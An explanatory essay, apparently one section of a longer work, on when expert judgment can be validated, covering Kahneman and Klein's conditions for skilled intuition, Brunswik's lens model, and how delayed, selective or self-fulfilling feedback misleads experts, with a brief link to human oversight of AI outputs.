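# When expert judgment can be validated: domains with and without feedback

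## Why experience and confidence do not prove skill

Expert judgment is the conclusion a trained person reaches about a case when no measurement or calculation settles it, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, what is making a patient ill, or whether a government will last the year. Hospitals, courts, armies and investment firms rely on these judgments. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have compared them with what later happened and found that accuracy varies enormously between fields. Some professionals judge very well, while others with as much experience and confidence do little better than guess.

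A weather forecaster, a clinician and a political analyst may each have twenty years' experience, confidence in their own judgment and the respect of their colleagues, but their judgment is not equally easy to check. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow, we can compare that forecast with tomorrow's weather, and later forecasts with the weather on a few hundred more days. A clinician who decides after an hour's interview that a patient can safely go home may never hear of it if the patient relapses in another city. An analyst who tells a ministry that a neighbouring regime will survive the decade has to wait ten years to find out whether that one prediction was right.

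Validating a judge means showing that the judge's conclusions are accurate by comparing them with outcomes or known answers. The outcome is how the matter being judged actually turned out. A cue is information available at the time of judgment that may indicate the outcome, as a falling barometer may indicate rain. Feedback is the information the judge receives about whether earlier judgments were right. An outcome can easily occur without feedback, as when a patient relapses and no one tells the clinician.

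The same terms apply to people who check the work of AI systems. An oversight task is judging whether an AI system's output or conduct is correct, safe or as intended. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring part of this task as signal detection, in which the relevant cues have to reach overseers in time, and overseers have to notice them and then interpret them correctly. For some outputs, a verifier can check correctness instead. A verifier is a procedure that automatically determines whether an output is correct, as a proof checker does for a formal proof. Where there is no verifier, a person has to judge, and that person may resemble either the forecaster or the analyst.

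### Commanders and nurses

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman spent much of their careers on opposite sides of the question of how far to trust experts. Klein studied professionals at work and came to admire their intuition. Kahneman, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, ran experiments in which intuition went wrong. He invited Klein to join what he called an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals work together on the point that divides them. Klein recalls in *Conversations With Kahneman* that it lasted about six years. It led to a joint paper in 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman and Klein wrote there that they had expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

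Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, grew out of work with firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, where more than one course of action was open. Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of them, the officer recognized a familiar type of situation and did what that type calls for, usually in under a minute. Many officers did not think they had made a decision.

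One fire officer's story shows what recognition can do. He led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and sprayed it with water, but this had too little effect. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought the cue was a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

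Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal nurses who could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not explain how. Klein's colleagues went through specific incidents with them step by step and compiled a list of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which was then used to train new nurses. Such cues may be hard to name partly because they work in combination. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes a dangerous bowel disease in newborns whose early signs mean little individually but suggest trouble when they occur together.

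These stories prove less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues stated that they studied how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, and they came across errors of judgment. An interview about a remembered incident can reveal a cue, but it doesn't show how often officers had the same feeling and the floor held. The nurses' case is somewhat stronger because a blood test doesn't depend on the nurse's opinion, but a collection of incidents still gives no rate of false alarms.

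The fireground interviews also suggest that commanders may be less able to rely on recognition when a fire is unfamiliar. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week, and the local crews had never faced anything like it. Recognition accounted for 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 in all the other incidents, and the commander eventually had to bring in consultants.

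### The illusion of validity

Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, descends from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found in a 1954 book that simple statistical formulas beat clinicians in almost every comparison. Kahneman read the book in 1955 as a lieutenant in the Israeli army. He told the Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow* that someone handed it to him when he had to set up an interview for combat soldiers.

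In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) describes assessing candidates for officer training. Eight strangers, wearing no insignia of rank, had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without the log touching the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, then graded each man's ability to lead. The grades felt obvious to them. Every few months, the assessors compared their forecasts with evaluations by commanders at the officer school, and every time the forecasts were barely better than blind guesses.

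Feedback had shown the assessors that their forecasts were nearly worthless in general, but this barely changed their confidence in their judgments of individual candidates. They felt as certain about the next batch as about the last. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity, the unjustified confidence that comes from a coherent impression.

Decades later Kahneman found the same thing in a firm that advised wealthy investors. The firm gave him eight years of results for some 25 advisers, whose bonuses depended mainly on those results. If some advisers had more skill than others, the same people should have tended to rank near the top each year. Kahneman correlated the rankings for each of the 28 pairs of years, and the average correlation was 0.01. When he presented this to the firm, nobody disputed it, and as far as he could tell, nobody acted on it.

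### Recognition and its two conditions

Kahneman and Klein reconciled the cases of the nurse and the army assessor using a definition of intuition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A nurse recognizes that an infant is gravely ill in much the same way that a child recognizes a dog, and neither can list the cues.

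If intuition is retrieval, skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must contain cues with a stable relationship to the outcome, and the judge must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The amount of practice needed varies a great deal. Chess masters hold an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns in memory and need about a decade to learn them, whereas a child can learn to recognize dogs after seeing fairly few.

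Buildings about to collapse and infants about to fall ill very probably give early signs. A share price gives no such public signs, because any public information that could predict it would already be in the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class as share prices, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at them than attentive newspaper readers. Signs can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker players, for example, lose many hands but still learn which bets are good. In other settings, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth called wicked, experience teaches the wrong lesson.

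When either condition fails, an answer comes to mind anyway. People told that Julie could read fluently at four immediately estimate her university grades by converting their impression of her reading into a grade. The army assessors had to predict performance in combat but answered an easier question about behavior at a wall. Substituting an easier question feels like recognition to the person doing it, and Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates the two. They attribute confidence largely to how consistent the evidence is, so weak evidence produces strong conviction when it all points one way.

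In studies of clinicians, confidence has some relation to accuracy, but one far too weak to certify anyone. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence across seven cases stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases but only 2% on difficult ones, where a reliable sign of accuracy would be most useful. *Periodontal precision* did find a correlation of 0.36 between dentists' confidence and their accuracy in classifying gum disease.

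Kahneman and Klein never fully agreed about how far to trust intuition in intermediate cases. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that most corporate decisions have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be a useful data point, which the executive should then examine deliberately. Kahneman was warier of intuition about anything an expert had not dealt with many times before.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein thought that professionals can have real skill in some tasks of their profession and none in others, which they called fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people performed well and others in which they performed badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

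This makes it risky to apply the two conditions to whole professions instead of task by task. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which argues for expert evaluation of AI systems, suggests that important tasks in diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet the conditions. Some probably do, but Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers, and Kahneman and Klein name analysts among the professionals who get late, rare and ambiguous feedback on their long-term misjudgments.

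### Credentials, reputation and validation

A degree shows that somebody completed a course of training, and a reputation shows what colleagues believe. To examine whether either tracks accuracy, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested 123 experts from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields in six workshops. Participants ranked themselves and each other on expected performance, then answered between five and ten factual questions from their own field. Self-rankings and peer rankings correlated at 0.85, and the agreement held even in workshops where people had heard only a one-minute introduction from each colleague.

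The rankings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. The groups were small and the questions few, and in five of the six workshops the higher-ranked people gave slightly better final answers, so status may be weakly related to accuracy. But the relationship was too weak to identify the good judges. Burgman concluded in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that only a test will separate the good experts from the poor ones.

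Klein's field nevertheless relies on peer judgment because fire captains, unlike chess players, have no ratings based on wins and losses, and no two fires are alike. Colleagues can still say that a fire would not have spread as far under a different captain. Kahneman and Klein accept this as a working definition of expertise if the colleagues agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects real success. Firefighters see the results of each other's work. Burgman's participants also agreed with each other, but their agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, even in workshops where most of them already knew one another professionally. Even good peer judgment only identifies the best people in a field, who can still do worse than a formula.

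Nor does a favorable environment guarantee that a particular person has learned from it. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, and many went on being swayed by a player's looks. The two conditions can therefore rule an expert out more safely than they can rule one in, and someone checking an expert would do well to proceed in this order:

1. Write down exactly what the person judges, and what event or known answer would count as the outcome.
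2. Estimate how well anyone could predict that outcome from the cues available at the time. If the answer is hardly at all, experience will not have helped.
3. Find out what feedback the person has received, how quickly and clearly it came, and on which cases.
4. Score a run of the person's judgments against the outcomes.
5. Compare that score with what a simple formula achieves on the same information.
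6. Test whether accuracy grows with practice and feedback, and whether it carries over to the cases that nobody can check.

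## Defining the judgment and estimating how predictable its outcome is

A physician makes many kinds of judgment and may be good at some and poor at others. Checking the physician's accuracy therefore requires picking one, such as whether a patient who goes home today will be back in hospital within 30 days. This question specifies the patient, the outcome and the time limit. No record could confirm or refute the claim that someone is a good diagnostician, because it specifies none of these.

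### One task at a time

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that decision researchers and cognitive scientists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers, who had a low opinion of experts, had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists, who admired experts, had mostly studied people who work on static problems, such as physicists.

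In the two lists that Kahneman and Klein take from Shanteau, experienced people performed well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. They performed poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Shanteau put three other professions, including auditors, on both lists. Auditing is a branch of accounting, which is on the first list, so the sorting depends on how narrowly a job is defined.

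Shanteau then looked for features that separate the tasks experts do well from the tasks they do badly:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it changes while they judge it |
| they judge objects | they judge behavior |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
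| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks down into parts | it does not |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

The table is a rough guide. Test pilots are on the good list, even though conditions change quickly during a test flight. Some of the features may be results of expertise as much as causes, since a field that understands its problems will develop objective analyses and decision aids. And because the features tend to occur together, we can't tell from the lists which of them matter most. For example, predictability and feedback have separate rows, but many professions on the poor list lack both.

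The features belong to tasks, and a profession involves many tasks. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) argues that researchers should therefore assess experts on the specific tasks their field requires. Kahneman and Klein go further and think fractionated expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, is the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, predict routine temperature and rain better than hail.

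Klein was thinking of experts who keep doing the same task but run into an unfamiliar situation, such as firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Good experts often notice that something is wrong. Kahneman was thinking of professionals who use knowledge suited to one purpose for another. A psychotherapist may know a patient closely and get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, then feel just as sure about long-term ones. This change of task is harder for the therapist to notice because the patient is still familiar.

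The clearest example comes from finance, where Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, separate valuing a company's stock from predicting how its price will change. An analyst can base a valuation on earnings, research spending, competition and market growth, and simply applying the market's current price-to-earnings ratio gets close to the price on which most analysts agree. But the same information is almost useless for predicting how the price will change. Matching the market price is only a modest test of a valuation, since that price is itself the product of many valuations.

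Sports experts can likewise estimate the margin by which one football team will beat another, but can't reliably pick the teams that will do better than the published estimate. Scouts in the National Football League can tell better college players from worse ones, and players chosen earlier do have better careers. Yet no team is reliably better at choosing than its rivals, because all of them have invested heavily in scouting. Assessing players as well as other teams do is a different judgment from finding players they have missed, and each needs its own record. Otherwise, a team that wants a scout to find missed players may hire one who can only match its rivals.

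*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) compiles results from earlier studies that show how much accuracy varies within a field. The results are correlations between judgments and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In finance, 43 bank loan officers who judged from financial profiles which large corporations had gone bankrupt reached 0.51, while 38 professional security analysts who predicted returns on securities reached 0.12. In medicine, nuclear medicine physicians who assessed the probability of coronary artery disease reached 0.47. Three pathologists' ratings of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, had a correlation of almost exactly zero with how long the patients lived. The studies differ in their judges and methods, and some are tiny, so the gaps are only indicative.

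The same collection shows why the definition has to name the outcome as well as the judgment. The two highest scores among the physicians were 0.62, for rating the severity of heart failure, and 0.53, for prescribing an antidepressant. Both studies compared the physicians' judgments with another expert's opinion, so the scores measure agreement between experts and would be just as high if the experts shared a mistake.

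### The lens model

Once the judgment is defined, the next step is to estimate how accurate anyone could be at it. The usual tool comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who in the early 1950s pictured the cues as a lens between the world and the judge. A pathologist can't see how many months a patient has left, but can see a slide whose features are related to survival. The pathologist gives those features some weight, knowingly or not. Accuracy depends on how closely those weights match the features' actual relationships to survival.

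Later researchers turned the picture into two regressions, which are formulas that predict one quantity from a weighted sum of others. One predicts the outcome, Y_e, from the cues X_1 to X_k. The other predicts the judge's judgment, Y_s, from the same cues:

Y_e = b_1·X_1 + b_2·X_2 + … + b_k·X_k + u

Y_s = w_1·X_1 + w_2·X_2 + … + w_k·X_k + v

The b's are the weights that best predict the outcome, and the w's are the weights that best reproduce the judge. The remainders u and v are whatever the cues leave unexplained on each side. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, then breaks accuracy into parts:

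r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes, and so the judge's accuracy.
- R_e, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It puts a number on environmental validity, meaning how strongly the available cues are related to the outcome.
- R_s, consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is 1 if the judge applies the same weights in every case.
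- G, matching or knowledge, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the world does.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders, u and v. It is above 0 if the judge picks up something real that the weighted sums miss.

The equation follows from regression, which leaves each remainder uncorrelated with the cues. The judgments and outcomes can therefore be related only through the predictions of the two formulas or through the remainders. If we put outcomes and judgments on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and the remainders have √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). Each term of the equation is the product of a pair's two standard deviations and its correlation, which is G for the predictions and C for the remainders.

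Suppose a college admissions officer predicts applicants' first-year grades from their school marks, a test score and a rating of their references. The best weighted sum of these cues has a correlation of R_e = 0.6 with actual grades. The officer's weights are nearly right (G = 0.9) but applied somewhat unevenly (R_s = 0.8). If C = 0, the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.43.

The most anyone could score with a weighted sum of these cues is 0.6, not 1, so the officer already achieves 72% of what is possible. Perfect consistency alone would raise the officer's score to 0.54, and perfect weights alone would raise it to 0.48. Perfecting both would raise it to 0.6, and further practice with the same cues and the same kind of weighting could add nothing. A flawless judge in a field where R_e is 0.2 would score only 0.2, less than half the officer's current score.

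However, R_e is a ceiling only for someone who adds up the listed cues. The second term of the equation covers judges who do something else, such as noticing an unrecorded cue or seeing that two cues mean trouble only when they occur together. If the admissions officer's C were 0.5 instead of 0, the second term would add 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.24, and accuracy would be 0.67, which is above R_e. The neonatal nurses are a plausible real case, since part of their skill would have shown up in C if the formula had included only the signs published at the time.

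### What it takes to measure the terms

To measure these quantities, a researcher assembles a set of cases and records the cue values, the expert's judgment and the eventual outcome for each. Regressing the outcomes on the cues gives R_e, and regressing the judgments on the cues gives R_s. The researcher then correlates the two sets of predictions to get G, the two sets of residuals to get C, and the raw judgments and outcomes to get r_a.

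Only one of the five, R_s, can be computed without outcomes. If nobody has recorded the outcomes, a researcher can show that an expert is consistent but not that the expert's judgments are accurate. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer, who may reason coherently and even eloquently from the stars to human behavior even if none of the predictions match reality. An astrologer who always applied the same rules would have an R_s close to 1.

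Even when outcomes are available, R_e is easy to misestimate. Regression weights are fitted to the recorded cases, including their noise, which inflates R_e. Ten cues with no bearing on the outcome, fitted to 30 cases, will on average appear to explain about a third of its variation, which corresponds to an R_e of nearly 0.6. Testing the weights on cases that were not used to fit them avoids this inflation. Errors in recording the cues or the outcome make the outcome look less predictable than it is. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected earlier studies for measurement error and similar flaws, the estimates of the lens model's components rose.

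R_s can also mislead, because a judge who uses the same method every time will still look inconsistent if no weighted sum of the cues can capture that method. Showing the judge some of the same cases twice is a more direct check. The regressions describe how judgments relate to cues and outcomes, but not how the judge reaches those judgments. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* tries to remedy this with a model of the process, though the limitation matters little for estimating a ceiling.

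The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathers 78 works published between 1954 and 2006 that made these measurements. They cover 259 environments, meaning particular tasks under particular conditions, and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The averages here come from that paper. The journal version, published under the same title in 2008, covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers.

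| Average | All 259 environments | Novice judges (200) | Expert judges (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Matching, G | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Remainder correlation, C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The remaining environments had judges with some training, or judges whose level of expertise Karelaia and Hogarth could not classify.

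Experts and novices mostly faced different tasks, and the experts' tasks were less predictable from the recorded cues, so the experts' lower accuracy isn't evidence that expertise makes people worse. After allowing for predictability and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no reliable difference between the groups in accuracy or matching, though the experts were more consistent. The experts' higher C suggests that they used cues the researchers hadn't recorded, or combined the recorded ones in ways that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

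The average R_e of 0.79 also does not show that professionals usually work in predictable environments, because 208 of the 259 environments came from laboratories, where the experimenter often decides how predictable the task will be. Karelaia and Hogarth also had to leave out every study with no data on the outcome, so the averages exclude the judgments that are hardest to validate.

### An unpredictable world or missing feedback

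Low accuracy can have different causes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The admissions officer's accuracy of 0.43 came from good knowledge (0.9) of a moderately predictable outcome (0.6). It would also be 0.43 if the officer had mediocre knowledge (0.6) of a highly predictable outcome (0.9). Training would help little in the first case, because the officer is already close to the limit, but in the second case accuracy could double.

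The same difficulty is starker for the pathologists, whose judgments had no relationship to survival. The slides may contain almost no information about how long a patient will live. Or they may contain plenty, and pathologists never learn to use it because they seldom hear what became of the patient. A hospital would stop asking for the prediction if it believed the first explanation, but would start sending pathologists the survival data if it believed the second.

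Comparing professions doesn't show whether poor judgment comes from low predictability or poor feedback, because predictability and feedback so often go together. Weather forecasters have both, while clinical psychologists, who deal with behavior that has many hidden causes, often have neither. Larrick and Feiler discuss the two separately for this reason, and the poor record of long-range political forecasters could come from a lack of either. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, accuracy across environments had a correlation of 0.77 with the judges' matching of the cues and only 0.40 with predictability, which is a reason not to attribute poor judgment to unpredictability too quickly. That pattern comes largely from laboratory tasks, though, and may not hold in professional life.

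A formula can help estimate how predictable an outcome is, because it doesn't depend on what the expert has had a chance to learn. A researcher fits the formula to cases with known outcomes, then tests it on new ones. If a weighted sum of features on the slides predicts how long new patients live, the slides contain usable information, whether or not the pathologists used it well. When a formula beats the experts, their failure can't be due entirely to the outcome being unpredictable. The formula's accuracy on new cases is a lower bound on how predictable the outcome is, and a better formula or a better judge might show that it is more predictable.

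But experts who do worse than a formula did not necessarily lack feedback. Kahneman and Klein point out that the formulas that beat clinicians were often wrong too, just less often. They found no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had detected. Formulas win in such settings mainly because statistics can detect weak cues and a formula applies them the same way every time. The formula's own accuracy therefore matters. If it reaches 0.8 on new cases and the experts reach 0.1, the experts are missing something that people can normally learn, and the likely reason is absent or misleading feedback. If the formula reaches only 0.25, the cues may be too weak for anyone to learn from experience, and better feedback might not help much.

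When the formula fails as well, the result is much harder to interpret. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs an adequate list of cues, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it is unlikely to become obsolete. If any of these is missing, the formula can fail even when the outcome is perfectly predictable. A formula that only adds up cues can also miss an outcome that depends on a particular combination of them.

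If even one person judges accurately over enough cases to rule out luck, usable cues exist, even if no formula has found them. Experienced neonatal nurses, for example, were already recognizing infections in newborns before the interviews with them. If someone had run the comparison at that point with inexperienced nurses and a formula built from textbook signs, both might well have done badly, but it would have been wrong to conclude that infections give no early warning.

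When experts and formulas both fail to predict an outcome, the strength of the evidence that it is unpredictable depends on how hard people have looked for useful cues. One failed regression on five cues and 60 cases is weak evidence. Repeated failures with more cues, more cases and more flexible formulas are stronger evidence, and the evidence is strongest when there is also a reason to expect failure. Both conditions hold for share prices, because investors have spent enormous sums looking for public information that predicts price changes, and whenever they find some, their own trading moves the price until the information no longer helps. For most professional judgments, nobody has searched nearly as hard or has a comparable argument for why predictive cues should be missing.

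## Checking what feedback the expert receives

Experts can't learn from a predictable outcome if they never hear about it. Hearing about only some outcomes can be even worse, because these may be a misleading sample from which the expert learns something false. Checking an expert's feedback means finding out what they saw after each judgment and which outcomes they never learned about.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

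Hogarth introduced the terms kind and wicked in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. A kind learning environment provides accurate, plentiful feedback that links outcomes to the judgments that preceded them, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact. People acquire information in a learning setting and apply it in a target setting. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches and wicked if it differs systematically.

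Their example is a personnel manager who has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their performance at work, and who now uses the test to choose among new applicants. The two settings can relate in six ways:

| Learning setting and target setting | Hiring example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
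| The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | The firm never hired low scorers, so the manager has not seen how they perform | Wicked |
| The target setting lacks some of the learning cases | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed | Wicked |
| They overlap, but something systematic separates them | Past hires had excellent mentors, who raised their performance | Wicked |
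| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

More experience can average out random error but not systematic mismatch. If scores predict performance imperfectly, the manager's estimate of the relationship will improve as more cases come in. But if the firm never hires low scorers, the manager will learn nothing about how they would perform, even after another thousand hires. The last row doesn't quite fit the list, because the fault there is the manager's choice of cue. With good feedback on every applicant, the manager would soon learn that appearance predicts nothing.

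People tend to assume that the setting in which they learned matches the one in which they now make judgments. Hogarth and colleagues point out that this is the simplest assumption, and that even someone who knows that cases are missing from their experience may have no clear way to correct for them. When someone judges poorly in a kind environment, where the two settings do match, Hogarth and colleagues attribute the error to the person, who may have combined good information badly.

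A difficult field can still give its practitioners accurate feedback, so difficulty alone does not make it wicked. Predictions can even be less accurate in a very noisy kind environment than in a wicked one. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a publication on business expertise, makes a related point about domains where cases that go by the same name vary so much that general principles are of limited use. Estimating how long a new software feature will take is one example, because every feature and every codebase is different. Yet the engineer finds out, often within weeks, how long the work took. Well-structured problems can also lack feedback. A student who solves quadratic equations but never sees the answers will not discover a mistaken method.

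The essay concludes that people can build a kinder learning environment in any field, for example by keeping a journal of their decisions. People can improve their feedback this way, but feedback can't supply cues that don't exist. An investor who carefully records every prediction of a share price may learn only that the predictions are worthless, which is well worth knowing but wouldn't make the investor better at predicting prices.

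### Delay, ambiguity and too few cases

Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and they apply the same definition of rain every time. Few jobs come close to the ideal learning environment, which Larrick and Feiler compare to a video game, where players get clear cues, immediate results and a fresh start after every failure.

Delayed feedback is harder to learn from because the judge forgets which cues led to the judgment, and other events intervene before the outcome arrives. Meanwhile, the judge may apply the same faulty rule to hundreds of new cases. A simple check is to compare how long outcomes take to arrive with how long people stay in the job. If analysts forecast ten years ahead but change posts every three years, they will have moved on before the outcome is known. A dated note of the judgment and its reasons helps, partly because hindsight makes outcomes look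 more predictable than they were.

Ambiguous feedback is a problem even when it arrives promptly. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a review of research on judgment and choice, describes the psychologist Berndt Brehmer's argument that learning from experience is much harder than learning in a classroom or laboratory. People may not know that there is anything to learn, or what it is, and they often can't tell whether they have learned it. One example is what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War.

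Two colleagues can test whether the feedback is ambiguous by separately marking a set of the expert's old judgments right or wrong, based on what happened afterwards. If they often disagree, the outcomes are too unclear for the expert to have learned much from them, and the expert has probably been free to count doubtful cases as successes.

With too few cases, luck is hard to distinguish from skill. Suppose an analyst makes ten yes-or-no predictions, each as likely to come true as not, and gets seven right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 17% of the time. For 70 right out of 100, the coin tosser's chance would drop to about one in 25,000, provided the predictions were independent. Many important decisions come up only a few times in a career, so an executive with thirty years' experience may have made only three large acquisitions. Years of service are therefore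 a poor substitute for a count of judgments with known outcomes. If failures are rare, even thousands of cases may include too few failures for anyone to learn the signs that precede one.

### Missing and censored outcomes

Feedback is selective when the expert learns the outcomes of only some cases, usually those the expert accepted or treated. A manager sees how new hires perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. To learn whether a degree from a famous university predicts success, the manager would need to compare people with and without the degree, including people the firm rejected. Selective feedback appears in the records as missing outcomes, concentrated on one kind of decision.

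Selective feedback also corrects some mistakes and preserves others. If a recruiter thinks too highly of applicants from a certain college, the firm will hire more of them, and their poor work may change the recruiter's mind. If the recruiter thinks too little of them, perhaps because the first two did badly, the firm will stop hiring them and the recruiter will never see a counterexample. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who abandon a new process because it went badly at first.

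Sometimes cases are missing for reasons other than the judge's own decisions. Fund companies close their worst funds, so an investor who looks only at the past returns of surviving funds will overestimate what funds like these earn overall. Failed entrepreneurs are also less visible than successful ones, which can make starting a business look safer than it is.

Censoring is a subtler fault, in which the judge sees each outcome only up to some limit. Suppose a shop stocks 100 coats each month, and customers want 80 in the first month, 100 in the second and 120 in the third. The shop sells 80, 100 and 100. Average demand was 100, but average sales were about 93. If the manager mistakes sales for demand and orders 93 coats for each of the next three months, and demand follows the same pattern, average sales will fall to about 89, which seems to justify a still smaller order. Larrick and Feiler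 describe research in which people underestimated demand in this way despite training in supply chains and incentives to be accurate.

Censored outcomes tend to pile up at a single value, as when sales equal stock month after month. Managers may have the same problem with their staff. They notice when someone fails to complete a task, but seldom find out how much more someone who completes it could have done.

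### Judgments that change the outcome

Feedback can be quick, clear and complete but still very misleading. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century who was famous for recognizing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed the appearance of the tongue was the key sign, so he went from patient to patient feeling their tongues, and then predicted typhoid. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the infection on his hands.

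Every confirmed prediction gave him more reason to trust his method. His own record could not have exposed the error, however long he practised, but a comparison with similar patients he hadn't touched would have. The general way to detect this fault is to find cases where the expert made the judgment but nobody acted on it, and check whether the judgment still came true.

Acting on a correct judgment can also make it look wrong. If a nurse correctly suspects an infection and the infant gets antibiotics in time, the infant may never develop the symptoms that would have confirmed the nurse's suspicion. Someone who scored the nurse only on symptoms would record a false alarm.

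Hiring involves both selective feedback and the effects of action. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth examined how people become confident in judgments that have little or no validity. A numerical example along the lines of their argument shows how easily this can happen.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs, and half of the applicants would succeed without training. The recruiter has no skill and in effect picks at random, so about 100 of the 200 hires would succeed anyway. The firm then trains all 200, and 60 of the 100 who would have failed succeed as a result. The recruiter sees 160 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of 80%, and concludes that the interviews work.

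The recruiter never learns how the 800 rejected applicants would have done. Around 400 of them would have succeeded without training and around 640, or 80%, with it. That is the same success rate as the recruiter's choices, so 200 applicants drawn at random would have done as well.

The recruiter's success rate would look respectable at almost any level of skill. If s is the number of hires who would have succeeded anyway, and training rescues 60% of the rest, then:

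successes = s + 0.6 × (200 − s)

A skilled recruiter whose 200 choices included 160 natural successes would end up with 184 successes, or 92%. A recruiter who picked only people who would have failed would still see 120 successes, or 60%. Someone who saw only the 60% might think this recruiter was slightly better than a coin flip, even though every choice was wrong.

Memory probably makes this harder to notice. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments in which people remembered how often something happened as a count rather than a proportion. Working out a proportion takes more effort because it also requires attention to the times the event didn't happen. The recruiter can easily recall dozens of successful hires, but the relevant comparison is with rejected applicants, whom the recruiter met for an hour and never saw again.

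The firm could find out by hiring a few applicants at random, training them like everyone else and comparing the results, but few firms would knowingly hire people their recruiter had turned down. Einhorn and Hogarth, following the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, note that experiments are the most powerful way to learn how things are related but also the least feasible.

### Outcomes for defendants in jail

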